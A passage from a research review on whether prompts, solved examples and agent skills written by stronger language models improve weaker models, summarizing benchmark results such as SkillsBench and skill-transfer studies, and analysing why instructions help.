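GPT-5.6 Luna did best with the original instruction. Two of the optimizers found nothing better in any of their three runs, and the other four lowered Luna's average. Solved examples chosen by BootstrapFewShot lowered it the most, from 31.7% to 23.2%. Luna writes about 1,500 tokens before it gives a move, so it may already consider most of what a prompt could suggest. Muse Spark, which writes even more, didn't improve significantly either. But long reasoning can't be the only explanation, since GPT-4o Mini and Haiku answer almost immediately and gained little or nothing.

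### Were the gains just fewer illegal moves?

Lesort and colleagues don't report how often the models made illegal moves on the puzzles after optimization, so it is unknown how much of the gains came from fewer illegal or badly formatted moves. The available evidence suggests that only a small share did. Jev chooses from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't make an illegal move, and it still gained two points. Muse Spark had the most illegal moves to correct and hardly improved.

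Eliminating illegal moves could have helped Flash Lite more than Jev, Qwen or DeepSeek. If illegal moves were equally common in all puzzles, and their replacements were right as often as the model's other moves, eliminating them would account for roughly one to three points of its 7.6-point gain. But Flash Lite's winning prompts contain no additional formatting instructions. When it played from ordinary opening positions, 5 of its 278 attempted moves were illegal with the starting prompt, compared with 10 of 267 with the optimized one.

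### Instructions or solved puzzles

Flash Lite's gain came mostly from solved examples. Its three winning prompts average 930 characters, of which about 78% are examples and 22% are chess guidance. The researchers print one of them in full, and it contains only the original sentence and three solved positions, with no advice from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The next table compares the gains from different kinds of changes for the four models that improved significantly. BootstrapRandomSearch represents the methods that only add examples.

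| Target model | New instruction only (COPRO) | Solved puzzles only | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

Flash Lite's 7.6-point gain, the largest in the benchmark, is poor evidence that a stronger model's instructions help a weaker one. Solved puzzles alone gave Flash Lite 6.9 of those points. COPRO's instructions gave it 2.8 points, but that gain varied so much between runs that it isn't significant.

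The other three models are better evidence, though their gains are small. They did best with GEPA's prompts, which contain long chess instructions, some formatting rules and a sentence giving the model a role, such as chess expert. DeepSeek is the clearest case because it gained almost nothing from examples or from COPRO's shorter instructions. GEPA's writer had an advantage over COPRO's because it could read comments on the model's mistakes. For example, the comment on a legal but wrong move was to reconsider checks, captures, threats and the opponent's replies.

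### Transfer to other models and to whole games

The researchers then gave each model the best prompts from the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Flash Lite's prompt had helped that model a lot, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven others. Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven models that received it, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. DeepSeek did better with Jev's prompt (17.6%) than with any prompt optimized for DeepSeek.

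Jev is one of the weakest of the eight at chess, so the strength of the target model doesn't explain why its prompt worked so widely. One possible reason is that Jev can't make format errors, so all of its mistakes were about chess, and advice on chess is more likely to apply to other models.

Better puzzle scores did not clearly lead to better play. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen played up to ten moves at a time against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The optimized prompts did not improve the average quality of their moves by a statistically significant margin. Some results were still encouraging, with Stockfish checkmating DeepSeek in 6 of 30 games instead of 9, and Qwen in 9 instead of 14.

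### When the scores can't tell prompts apart

An optimizer can only improve a prompt if the scores show which prompts are better. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when this is possible. Suppose there are N prompts for one question, prompt n has a true chance pₙ of producing a correct answer, and the target model answers M times with each prompt. The expected variance of the measured scores is

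(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. The first term is noise, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers and shrinks as M grows. The second is the real difference between the prompts. If a model answers a question eight times and is right about half the time, noise alone typically moves the score by about 18 points, enough to hide a real difference of five.

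Gao and colleagues measured the real differences between prompts and the noise for Qwen3 4B. The differences were larger than the noise on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise constraints on its output, but smaller than the noise on AIME, a set of competition math problems. Accordingly, GEPA improved the model on IFBench but not on AIME. This suggests that, at least for this model, the wording of a prompt matters more for the form of an answer than for hard mathematics.

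Using more training questions didn't solve the problem on AIME. Different prompts worked better on different questions, so the differences between prompts canceled out in the average. Training on just two AIME questions, chosen because scores on them differed most between prompts, worked better. The resulting prompt also helped on other reasoning tests and with a larger Qwen model.

### Small models that rejected too many queries

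Sometimes optimization mostly changes which answer a model gives when it is in doubt. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, tested small models as the first stage of a larger system. The model must label each query as law, finance or healthcare, or reject it if it is unsafe or about something else. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the model's accuracy on valid queries (a) and its accuracy on queries it should reject (b), so a model that rejects everything scores zero.

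With the standard prompt, Granite 4 Tiny rejected 99.8% of unsuitable queries but labelled only 37.3% of valid ones correctly. The researchers tried three alternatives on seven models: a restructured prompt without examples, the same prompt with solved examples, and GEPA with GPT-5.4 as the writer. Each cell below gives accuracy on valid queries, accuracy on unsuitable ones, and the overall score.

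| Target model | Standard prompt | Restructured, no examples | With solved examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Tiny | 37.3 / 99.8 / 54.3 | 90.9 / 76.5 / 83.1 | 94.9 / 67.2 / 78.7 | 95.1 / 71.4 / 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.5 / 99.3 / 81.8 | 67.2 / 92.9 / 78.0 | 87.9 / 94.0 / 90.9 | 92.4 / 75.3 / 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.4 / 90.7 / 90.6 | 79.1 / 82.3 / 80.6 | 93.8 / 56.4 / 70.4 | 93.5 / 72.4 / 81.6 |

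With solved examples, Granite's accuracy rose by 57.6 points on valid queries but fell by 32.6 points on queries it should have rejected. Much of this change could come from Granite choosing one of the three subjects more often, without getting better at telling valid queries from unsuitable ones. The evidence of a real improvement is stronger for Mistral 7B, which gained 18.4 points on valid queries and lost only 5.3 on the others.

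Šléher and colleagues conclude that the models had the necessary knowledge but struggled to follow the required format. The claim about knowledge is convincing, since a few lines of prompt can't teach Granite what a legal question is. The claim about format is less convincing, because Granite gave the rejection label correctly almost every time. It could evidently produce a permitted label, unless the marking program counted unreadable replies as rejections.

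GPT-5.4's revisions added little. GEPA started from the prompt with solved examples, but it did not give the best score for any of the seven models and scored below the standard prompt for four. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Qwen3.5 2B had no excess rejections to correct, and all three alternative prompts made it worse.

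## Agent skills written for strong models and used by weak ones

Most of the tasks discussed so far need only one reply. An agent instead works in a loop, as GPT-4 did when it wrote AgentInstruct's instructions, and can open files and run programs along the way. Developers now give agents written instructions as skills. A skill is a folder of material for one kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets. It always contains a text file with a name, a short description and the instructions, and can include scripts, reference documents and worked examples. The agent usually sees only the description at first and loads the rest if the skill seems to fit the task.

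Skills raise the same question as GPT-4's instructions for smaller models. But skills are longer and their tasks take more steps, so the text can leave out more and a weak model has more chances to go wrong. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million public skills. The median main text file is about 1,200 tokens long, over four times the average for AgentInstruct. About 60% of the downloadable skills consist of this file alone.

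### Gains from well-chosen skills

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to cybersecurity. Most would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with skills that contributors wrote from experience or took from public repositories. A program checks the agent's work. People chose these skills, so the benchmark measures how much good skills help, not whether a stronger model can write them.

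The researchers tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the program that gives the model tools and loads its skills. Every configuration attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 improved. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, gained the least (4.1 points), and GLM 5.1, which was near the middle without skills, gained the most (25.7 points).

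A typical skill would probably help less, because the researchers took their skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference.

Some of the largest gains seem to come from specialist knowledge. In one task, the agent must use river-flow records to find stations at risk of flooding. The skill names the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this and gives the exact function calls. Agents succeeded in 1 of 54 runs without the skill and in 37 of 54 with it. Gains were smallest in mathematics (9.7 points) and software engineering (11.6), two fields that models' training data probably covers well.

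Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, but that is only four fewer successes in 54 runs and could be chance. Li and colleagues read some of the transcripts and blame skills that prescribe a complex method where a simple one would do, or a tool that the agent can't debug. Very long skills raised the pass rate by an average of only 0.7 points, though just five tasks had them.

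Small models with skills sometimes beat larger models without them. MiniMax M2.7 had a pass rate of 34.9% with skills, compared with 32.7% for GLM 5.1 and 29.7% for MiniMax M3 without them. With skills, GLM 5.1 reached 58.4% and MiniMax M3 reached 53.0%, so the weaker model scored higher only when the stronger ones had no skills. Similarly, in the AgentInstruct experiments, Llama-2-70b-chat beat GPT-3.5 Turbo only when GPT-3.5 Turbo did not have the same kind of instructions.

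The researchers also had three strong models write their own skills. One session wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with them. Pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The curated skills had raised pass rates on the same tasks by 18 to 25 points.

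This is weaker evidence against model-written skills than it seems. Li and colleagues checked 12 runs with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and in 10 of them the solving session never opened or mentioned the new skills. Unopened skills should leave the score unchanged, so they can't explain a drop of 11 points. Claude sometimes used up the run writing the skill and never started solving the task. One generated skill did contain a harmful error, giving the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the agent's answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed the marking program to accept this reading of the task too.

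### A good skill for GPT-5.4 and a bad one for smaller models

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill that already helps a strong model also helps a weak one. They used three benchmarks: SpreadsheetBench (200 requests from online forums to edit a workbook), OfficeQA (70 questions that require finding figures in old US Treasury bulletins) and DABench (150 questions about data files).

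They started from public skills, using Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill for SpreadsheetBench and pairs of skills by other authors for OfficeQA and DABench. These raised GPT-5.4's pass rate by 8.5 points on SpreadsheetBench, 4.3 on OfficeQA and 4.0 on DABench. The strong Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B, gained 4.5 points on SpreadsheetBench and 1.3 on DABench, where the gain amounted to only two questions.

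The table gives each weak model's pass rates. The last column is for the skill after the researchers' method adapted it to that model.

| Weak model | Benchmark | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | OfficeQA | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | DABench | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
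| gpt-5.4-mini | OfficeQA | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | DABench | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SpreadsheetBench | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | DABench | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

Models did worse with the original skill than with no skill in six of the eight cases, and the average change was -4.3 points. Five of the six drops are less than twice their standard error, including gpt-5.4-mini's fall from 48.0% to 39.5%. Together, the drops are still fairly convincing, and Qwen3.5-2B's 12-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

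### Comparing a strong run with a weak one

To adapt a skill, Lan and colleagues first have the strong model attempt 20 training tasks, with up to five tries at each. They keep the tasks it solves and then repeat four steps, in which the strong model also does the analysis and editing.

1. The weak model attempts the same tasks with the current skill. The strong model turns each pair of transcripts into two lists of steps. Each step gets one of six broad roles (setup, execution, validation, recovery, output or other) and a specific name.
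2. A program pairs up the steps and calculates how different the two lists are.
3. The strong model looks for steps that the weak model left out, did less thoroughly, took wrongly or took in a different order, and for skills it failed to load. It groups the problems that recur across tasks.
4. The strong model edits the skill to fix these problems.

After at most six rounds, the researchers keep the version with the best score on 30 other tasks.

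The measure of difference is an edit distance, the cheapest way of turning one list into the other. Pairing two steps costs nothing if both the role and the name match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the name matches and 1 if neither does. Each step without a partner costs 1, and the pairs must keep the order of both lists. For lists of m and n steps,

distance = (cost of the pairs + number of unpaired steps) / (m + n)

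In the paper's example, each model takes five steps and the lowest total penalty for pairing them is 4.0, so the distance is 4.0/(5 + 5) = 0.40. If the weak model had copied the strong one exactly but skipped one step, the distance would be 1/(5 + 4), or about 0.11. Pairing two unrelated steps adds a penalty of 1, while leaving both unpaired adds 2, so the distance between two five-step runs can't exceed 5/10, or 0.50. The two runs in the example, at 0.40, are therefore very different.

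One report describes a problem this comparison found in gpt-4.1-mini. An earlier edit had taught the model to recalculate a workbook after changing it, but it often stopped there. On one task it checked row 4 instead of row 3. On another, its check printed nothing and the model still reported success. GPT-5.4 replaced the earlier advice with a requirement to reopen the saved file and read particular cells, including the first and last ones edited.

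On SpreadsheetBench, gpt-4.1-mini passed 15.5% of the tasks with no skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the adapted one. Adapting the skill therefore added 23 points, which closed 55% of the gap to GPT-5.4's 67.5%. The comparison with GPT-5.4 may account for only about half of that gain, because EvoSkill, a rival method that uses only the weak model's own failures, much like GEPA, reached 36.5%.

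This case is also by far the most favorable of the eight. Adapted skills beat the originals by an average of 12.8 points, but they beat using no skill by only 8.5 points, or 5.0 if this case is left out. A good part of the gain over the original skills came from undoing harm those skills had caused.

### Do omitted steps explain the harm?

Lan and colleagues think the original skills leave out steps that a strong model takes anyway, such as inspecting a sheet before editing it and checking the result afterwards. A weak model follows the text and skips them. The adapted skills spell these steps out, and in all eight cases the weak model's runs were closer to the strong model's with the adapted skill than with the original.

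Omitted steps can explain why a skill fails to help, but they don't easily explain why a weak model does worse with the skill than without it, since the model has no reminder to check its work in either case. To do harm, a skill has to replace something the model would have done better on its own.

The distances also fit the explanation poorly. In four of the six harmed cases, the original skill lowered the weak model's pass rate but brought its runs closer to the strong model's. For gpt-5.4-mini on SpreadsheetBench, the pass rate dropped by 8.5 points while the distance fell from 0.227 to 0.111. Part of the fall in distance may be automatic, because loading the skill counts as a step and a run without the skill can't include it. The measure also ignores how well the model carries out a step. A check of the wrong cells still counts as a check, so the weak model may have gone through the right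 steps and done them badly.

Weak models may also follow bad rules too literally. The original spreadsheet skill requires formulas and forbids writing in calculated values, but some users want calculated values, and one training task explicitly asks for them. The adapted skill for gpt-5.4-mini makes the rule depend on the request. A strong model may already ignore such a rule when it conflicts with the request. Following rules too literally would explain how a skill can be worse than no skill, and it resembles the harm from GPT-4's advice to answer math problems in complete sentences. The evidence is only suggestive, because gpt-4.1-mini wrote calculated values on that training task despite the rule. A direct test would change only the rules in one version of the skill and add only the missing steps in another.

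The adapted skills also helped GPT-5.4. Its pass rate on SpreadsheetBench rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the version written for gpt-4.1-mini, and to 81.3% with the one for gpt-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.4 only sometimes takes the steps that the original skill leaves out. If so, the original skill was incomplete for both strong and weak models.

The adapted spreadsheet skill also raised gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2%. This suggests that the edits help on more than one benchmark. But the original skill may have lowered the model's accuracy, and without a no-skill score it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from undoing that harm.

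### Skills that run as code

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. GPT-4o turned the patterns shared by successful runs on training tasks into a library of five Python functions. One typical pattern is to go to each place in turn, open it if possible, look for the object and take it once it turns up.

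With this library, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on 134 new tasks rose from 54.5% to 98.5%. GPT-4o, which had written the skills, scored 96.3% without the library, so the smaller model beat it by only three tasks. With the library, GPT-4o reached 99.3%.

The weak model can't leave out steps here, because the code carries them out. It only has to choose a function and supply details such as the name of the object. When GPT-4o used the library, each call replaced an average of 5.6 basic actions and as many as 33. Qwen3.5-9B needed 3.4 turns per task instead of 10.8.

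Guo and colleagues tried a text version of the procedures only with GPT-4o, which scored 97.0%, so we don't know whether Qwen could have followed them as text. GPT-4o had so few errors left to correct that its score can't show how much the code matters for a weak model.

The gains were much smaller on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 21.2% to 23.9% and Qwen3.5-4B from 10.1% to 18.7%, while GPT-4o-mini stayed at 18.0%. Websites vary more than ALFWorld's rooms, and 21.5% of function calls failed in the main tests, compared with none in ALFWorld.

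### Skills that one model developed and another used

In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models develop text skills. Each model attempted training tasks, analyzed its successes and failures, and proposed changes to its skills. The program kept a change only if it raised that model's score on separate validation tasks. The researchers then put the full text of each model's skills into other models' prompts. The table shows results on the two benchmarks where transfer was least reliable.

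| Target model | Benchmark | No skill | Skills by Qwen3.5-4B | Skills by Qwen3.6-27B | Skills by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | OfficeQA | 30.2 | 28.5 | 25.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | OfficeQA | 42.1 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OfficeQA | 48.6 | 48.5 | 47.7 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SpreadsheetBench | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SpreadsheetBench | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
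| Gemini 3.5 Flash | SpreadsheetBench | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

The 4B model's OfficeQA skills lowered its own score by 1.7 points and raised the 27B model's by 10.8. The 4B model had worked out a useful way to search long documents but couldn't reliably follow it. According to the researchers, small models got distracted in long documents and went back to their usual way of reading. The 27B model's skills lowered the 4B model's score further, to 25.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite similarly scored lower with instructions that had too many steps for it.

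Skills written by a weak model can also hurt a strong model's performance. The 4B model's spreadsheet skills cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. They contained workarounds for the small model's problems, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. They also called for many separate checks, which used up Gemini's limited number of actions.

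Still, a stronger model's skills rarely did harm in this experiment. When Qwen3.6-27B or Gemini wrote skills for the two smaller Qwen models, scores rose in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the other, the 4B model's score on OfficeQA fell.

Two other methods for improving skills through practice also produced skills that helped other models. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave skills developed for GPT-5.4 to its two smaller versions, mini and nano. Both models improved on both spreadsheets and mathematics, by 3.0 to 9.4 points. In three of the four cases, skills developed for the smaller model itself did better. The gap was widest on spreadsheets, where nano scored 23.5% with no skill, 26.5% with GPT-5.4's skill and 42.5% with its own.

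*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6's skills on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 across four benchmarks. The skills beat human-written ones in all eight comparisons, but that baseline is weak because human-written skills sometimes did worse than no skill. Compared with no skill, the transferred skills raised scores by 0.3 to 21.5 points in seven cases, and the paper's figures for the eighth are inconsistent. In the same seven cases, skills developed for the target model scored another 4 to 15 points higher.

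Lin and colleagues also had Qwen3.7-plus develop skills for three much smaller Qwen models on two simulated household-robot benchmarks. All six scores rose by 7.3 to 16.3 points.

### Skills that GPT-5.5 wrote once

In all these transfers, the writer had feedback from practice on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues also ran a test closer to AgentInstruct, in which GPT-5.5 wrote one skill for each of six benchmarks from a general description of the task, with no revision. The table lists the weakest models first and gives averages calculated from the reported scores, along with the change on OfficeQA alone.

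| Target model | Average with no skill | Average change | Change on OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 30.7 | 13.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.3 | 0.1 | −20.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 55.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (the writer) | 58.8 | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7 | −0.2 | −29.6 |

The three weakest models gained more than any other model except GPT-5.5 itself. This is evidence against the idea that text from a strong model generally misleads weak ones. On OfficeQA, however, GPT-5.5's skill helped GPT-5.4-mini and badly hurt the larger GPT-5.4, which model strength alone can't explain.

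The human-written skills in the same experiment give some support to Lan and colleagues. On ALFWorld, the skill raised the score of GPT-5.5, the strongest model, by 8.2 points and lowered the other six models' scores by 0.8 to 16.4 points. But the same experts' skills for OfficeQA helped six of the seven models.

### Why the results disagree

Several of these studies test the same target model, GPT-5.4-mini, so their results on it can be compared. The table gives its scores on SpreadsheetBench, with the first two rows from Lan and colleagues and the other four from Yang and colleagues.

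| Skill | No skill | With skill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public skill | 48.0 | 39.5 | −8.5 |
| The same skill, adapted to the model | 48.0 | 51.5 | 3.5 |
| Written once by GPT-5.5 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 0.7 |
| Written by a human expert | 36.1 | 42.9 | 6.8 |
| Developed for GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 45.5 | 9.4 |
| Developed for GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 47.5 | 11.4 |

The no-skill scores show that the two studies set the model up differently, so the changes are only roughly comparable between them. But within each study only the skill differs, and the result still varies by more than ten points, so the skill's content seems to explain much of the disagreement. The same model gained 11.5 points on SkillsBench, where people had matched the skills to the tasks.

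The most important difference in content is probably whether anyone had tested the text on the kind of task in the benchmark. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill was written for general use and includes conventions for financial models that may not matter for forum users' requests. WikiSkill, SkillOpt and SkillBoost kept a skill only if it raised a score on the benchmark's own practice tasks. This testing removes harmful rules, but it also gives the writer information about the benchmark that the author of a public skill lacks.

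Length may matter too. Anthropic's skill is about 250 lines or more, while the human-written skills in Yang and colleagues' tests have at most 516 tokens. A longer text gives a weak model more rules to misapply. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the edits that turned Anthropic's skill from harmful to helpful also made it longer.

The type of task also matters. In WikiSkill, seven of the 56 transfers between different models hurt performance, all on OfficeQA or SpreadsheetBench. Lan and colleagues also found harm on both benchmarks, which require long work on material that varies from task to task. ALFWorld, by contrast, has a small set of actions and recurring goals, so a fixed procedure fits nearly every task and can even be run as code.

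Finally, the target model must be able to follow the skill. The 27B model's spreadsheet skills raised scores by 18.4 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 26.2 for Qwen3.5-9B and 40.9 for the 27B model itself. In a test by Lin and colleagues on ALFWorld, skills added 11.1 points for gpt-oss-20b and 41.1 for the larger gpt-oss-120b. But the weakest models gained most from GPT-5.5's unrevised skills. Skills developed through practice may contain more demanding procedures, which stronger models would be better at following.

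## Why instructions help: procedure, computation, knowledge or recognition of the task

Instructions raise scores partly by getting the target model to answer in a form the marking program accepts. Some gains remain when the required form is the same with and without the instruction, as in the shift cipher experiment. Four explanations could account for these gains, and each leads to a testable prediction.

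| Explanation | What the instruction does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better order of steps | Gives a sequence that avoids the target's usual mistakes | Shuffling the steps removes the gain |
| More reasoning | Leads the target to write more before it answers | Any prompt that produces equally long reasoning works as well |
| Missing knowledge | Supplies a fact or method that the target lacks | The target can't write an equally good instruction for itself |
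| Recognition | Makes clear which familiar task this is | A few words naming the task work as well as a full method |

One instruction can help in several of these ways. For example, a numbered list of steps may also mention a useful fact, and following the list usually makes the reasoning longer.

### A better order of steps

Suppose someone throws two dice and wants the probability that the product is a multiple of 5. Six of the 36 outcomes have a 5 on the first die and six have a 5 on the second. Adding these gives 12, but this counts the double 5 twice, so the right answer is 11/36. A model that can do every part of this calculation may still leave out the correction for double counting, and a written reminder could prevent that.

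In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B write reminders of this kind. The model solved 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset, criticized its solutions and turned the lessons into 785 short named instructions, called behaviors, in seven topics. The prompt for each test problem included behaviors from the same topic, so these behaviors resemble task-level instructions for algebra or geometry.

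With the behaviors, the 70B model and Qwen3-32B used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens on this and a harder mathematics test, at about the same or better accuracy. When the models had plenty of room to reason, the main benefit was shorter solutions. The behaviors seem mostly to have saved the models from working out methods they could already derive on their own.

In the published part of its solution to the dice problem, the 70B model identified the risk of counting the double 5 twice before it named the behavior for correcting this. It may therefore have been able to make the correction without the reminder.

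A collection of behaviors has no fixed order, so this experiment is better evidence that instructions help by supplying ready-made methods than by putting steps in the right sequence. There is little evidence on whether the order of steps matters. Weak agents did better once a skill required checks they had been leaving out, which fits the explanation that instructions supply methods. However, Llama-2-70b-chat solved the printed coin-flip example with its own method instead of the one in GPT-4's instruction.

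### More reasoning before the answer

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, puts every token through the same number of layers. A model can therefore do more computation on a problem by writing out intermediate results, which it can also use later. So an instruction could help just by leading the target to write more, whatever its content.

Solution length affects accuracy. Didolkar and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they allowed longer solutions, with or without behaviors. In 2022, adding the phrase "Let's think", which describes no method, more than tripled InstructGPT's accuracy on MultiArith.

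But length can't be the whole explanation, since the behaviors made solutions shorter without lowering accuracy. In another test by the same researchers, accuracy and length rose together. The 70B model made 16 short attempts at each AIME problem, wrote behaviors from them, and then tried the problem again. Accuracy was up to 10% higher than when the model revised one earlier attempt. But the comparison favors the behaviors in two ways, because the model wrote more when using them and they drew on 16 attempts instead of one.

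If reading extra text, as opposed to writing it, were enough to help a model, irrelevant text would raise accuracy too. But "Abrakadabra!" slightly lowered InstructGPT's accuracy, and the trivia that Agrawal and colleagues added to a prompt lowered accuracy far more, though they had searched for text that would have that effect.

### Facts and methods that the target lacked

The SkillsBench task about flood risk is the clearest case of instructions supplying knowledge. Agents almost always failed it without a skill that named the right statistical distribution, information that a better order of steps could not have provided.

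*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested more directly whether it matters which model supplies the facts. It used StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps. A good explanation for these questions consists mainly of relevant facts. Flan-T5-Large, a small Google model, answered 58% of the questions correctly with its own explanations and up to 63% with explanations from the larger Flan-T5-XL. LLaMA-65B's explanations raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by about 8 points. Explanations from Flan-T5-Large lowered Flan-T5-XL's accuracy.

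These explanations are hints for single questions, and the models also saw solved examples, so the results don't carry over directly to task-level instructions. A hint can also reveal the answer. The researchers checked up to 100 explanations by hand to make sure that none stated it outright, and on arithmetic problems the teacher gave only the first step. But a fact can settle a yes-or-no question without stating the answer. The student's accuracy fell to chance once the teacher had explained the 60% of questions on which its explanations would do the most harm. The student evidently relied heavily on the explanations, so its score partly measures how good the teacher's answers were.

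Another of their tests comes closer to a task-level instruction. LLaMA-65B explained ten examples, two at a time, and LLaMA-7B kept them in its prompt while it answered new questions without further help. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when the examples had no explanations. When LLaMA-7B wrote the explanations itself, its accuracy fell as it added more of them. The stronger model's explanations therefore contained something the weaker model couldn't write, probably a better way of reasoning, because the facts that explain one question rarely help answer another.

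Saha and colleagues give fairly good evidence that using a stronger model to write the instructions matters, but the AgentInstruct experiments give little. In those experiments, GPT-4's instructions were only slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and most of the reasoning gains came on datasets for which the web search had found nothing useful. Supplied knowledge seems to matter most when a task depends on a specialized fact or method, and most of the older reasoning datasets don't.

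### Recognizing a familiar task

A language model's training data includes film reviews followed by verdicts, by translations and by more reviews, so a review alone doesn't establish which should come next. An instruction can specify this without teaching the model anything about films or language.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat prompting in this way, as giving evidence to a model that already has expectations about possible tasks. In simplified form,

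P(answer | instruction, question) = Σ P(task | instruction, question) × P(answer | task, question)

where the sum runs over the tasks that the model learned in training. An instruction changes the first factor, which is the model's estimate of what the task is. The second factor is the model's ability at each task, and it stays the same. If none of the learned tasks is close enough to the new one, no prompt will be sufficient, and only a change to the weights can help.

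Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found a way to measure recognition separately from learning. They gave models solved examples from 16 classification datasets in three versions:

- With the correct labels, a model can both recognize the task and learn from the examples.
- With random labels, "The movie is great" may come with the label "negative". The examples still reveal that the task is about sentiment, but a model can't learn from them which reviews are positive.
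- With arbitrary symbols for labels, such as 0 and 1, and no description of the task, a model has to learn from the examples what each symbol means. The researchers reassigned the symbols for every test question.

With random labels, models still did better than chance, and using a larger model or more examples helped little. The smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) scored about 10 points above chance. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly but large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels. So even small models could recognize a task, but learning a new rule from the prompt required a large model.

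The distinction applies to written instructions, but the measurements may not, because Pan and colleagues studied only classification, using models with no special training to follow instructions. Their models also had to infer each rule from examples, while an instruction can state it. They add that a large model might match the arbitrary symbols to a concept it already knows, which would be a more advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse use of examples.

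Task recognition explains the gains on the sarcasm task in BBH-Induct well, since the instruction helped mainly by making clear which statement to pick. It explains less of the gains on the shift cipher, where the prompt already named the task and some models still improved a lot.

### What a prefix can change in a fixed model

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit on what any text placed before a question can do. It concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each token draws on the others. Let A(i, j) be the share of attention that position i gives to token j of the question, so that the shares for each i add up to 1. Now put one extra token in front of the question, and let a(i) be the share of attention that position i gives to it. The new share for token j is

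A′(i, j) = (1 − a(i)) × A(i, j)

If a position divided its attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three question tokens, and the prefix takes half, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%. The ratios between them are unchanged. The output of the attention step at position i becomes

t′(i) = a(i) × v + (1 − a(i)) × t(i)

where t(i) is the output without the prefix and v is a vector that depends on the prefix but not on the question. The prefix can only pull the output toward v. A longer prefix allows more directions, but the ratios still don't change. Retraining the weights can change both the ratios and the output in any way.

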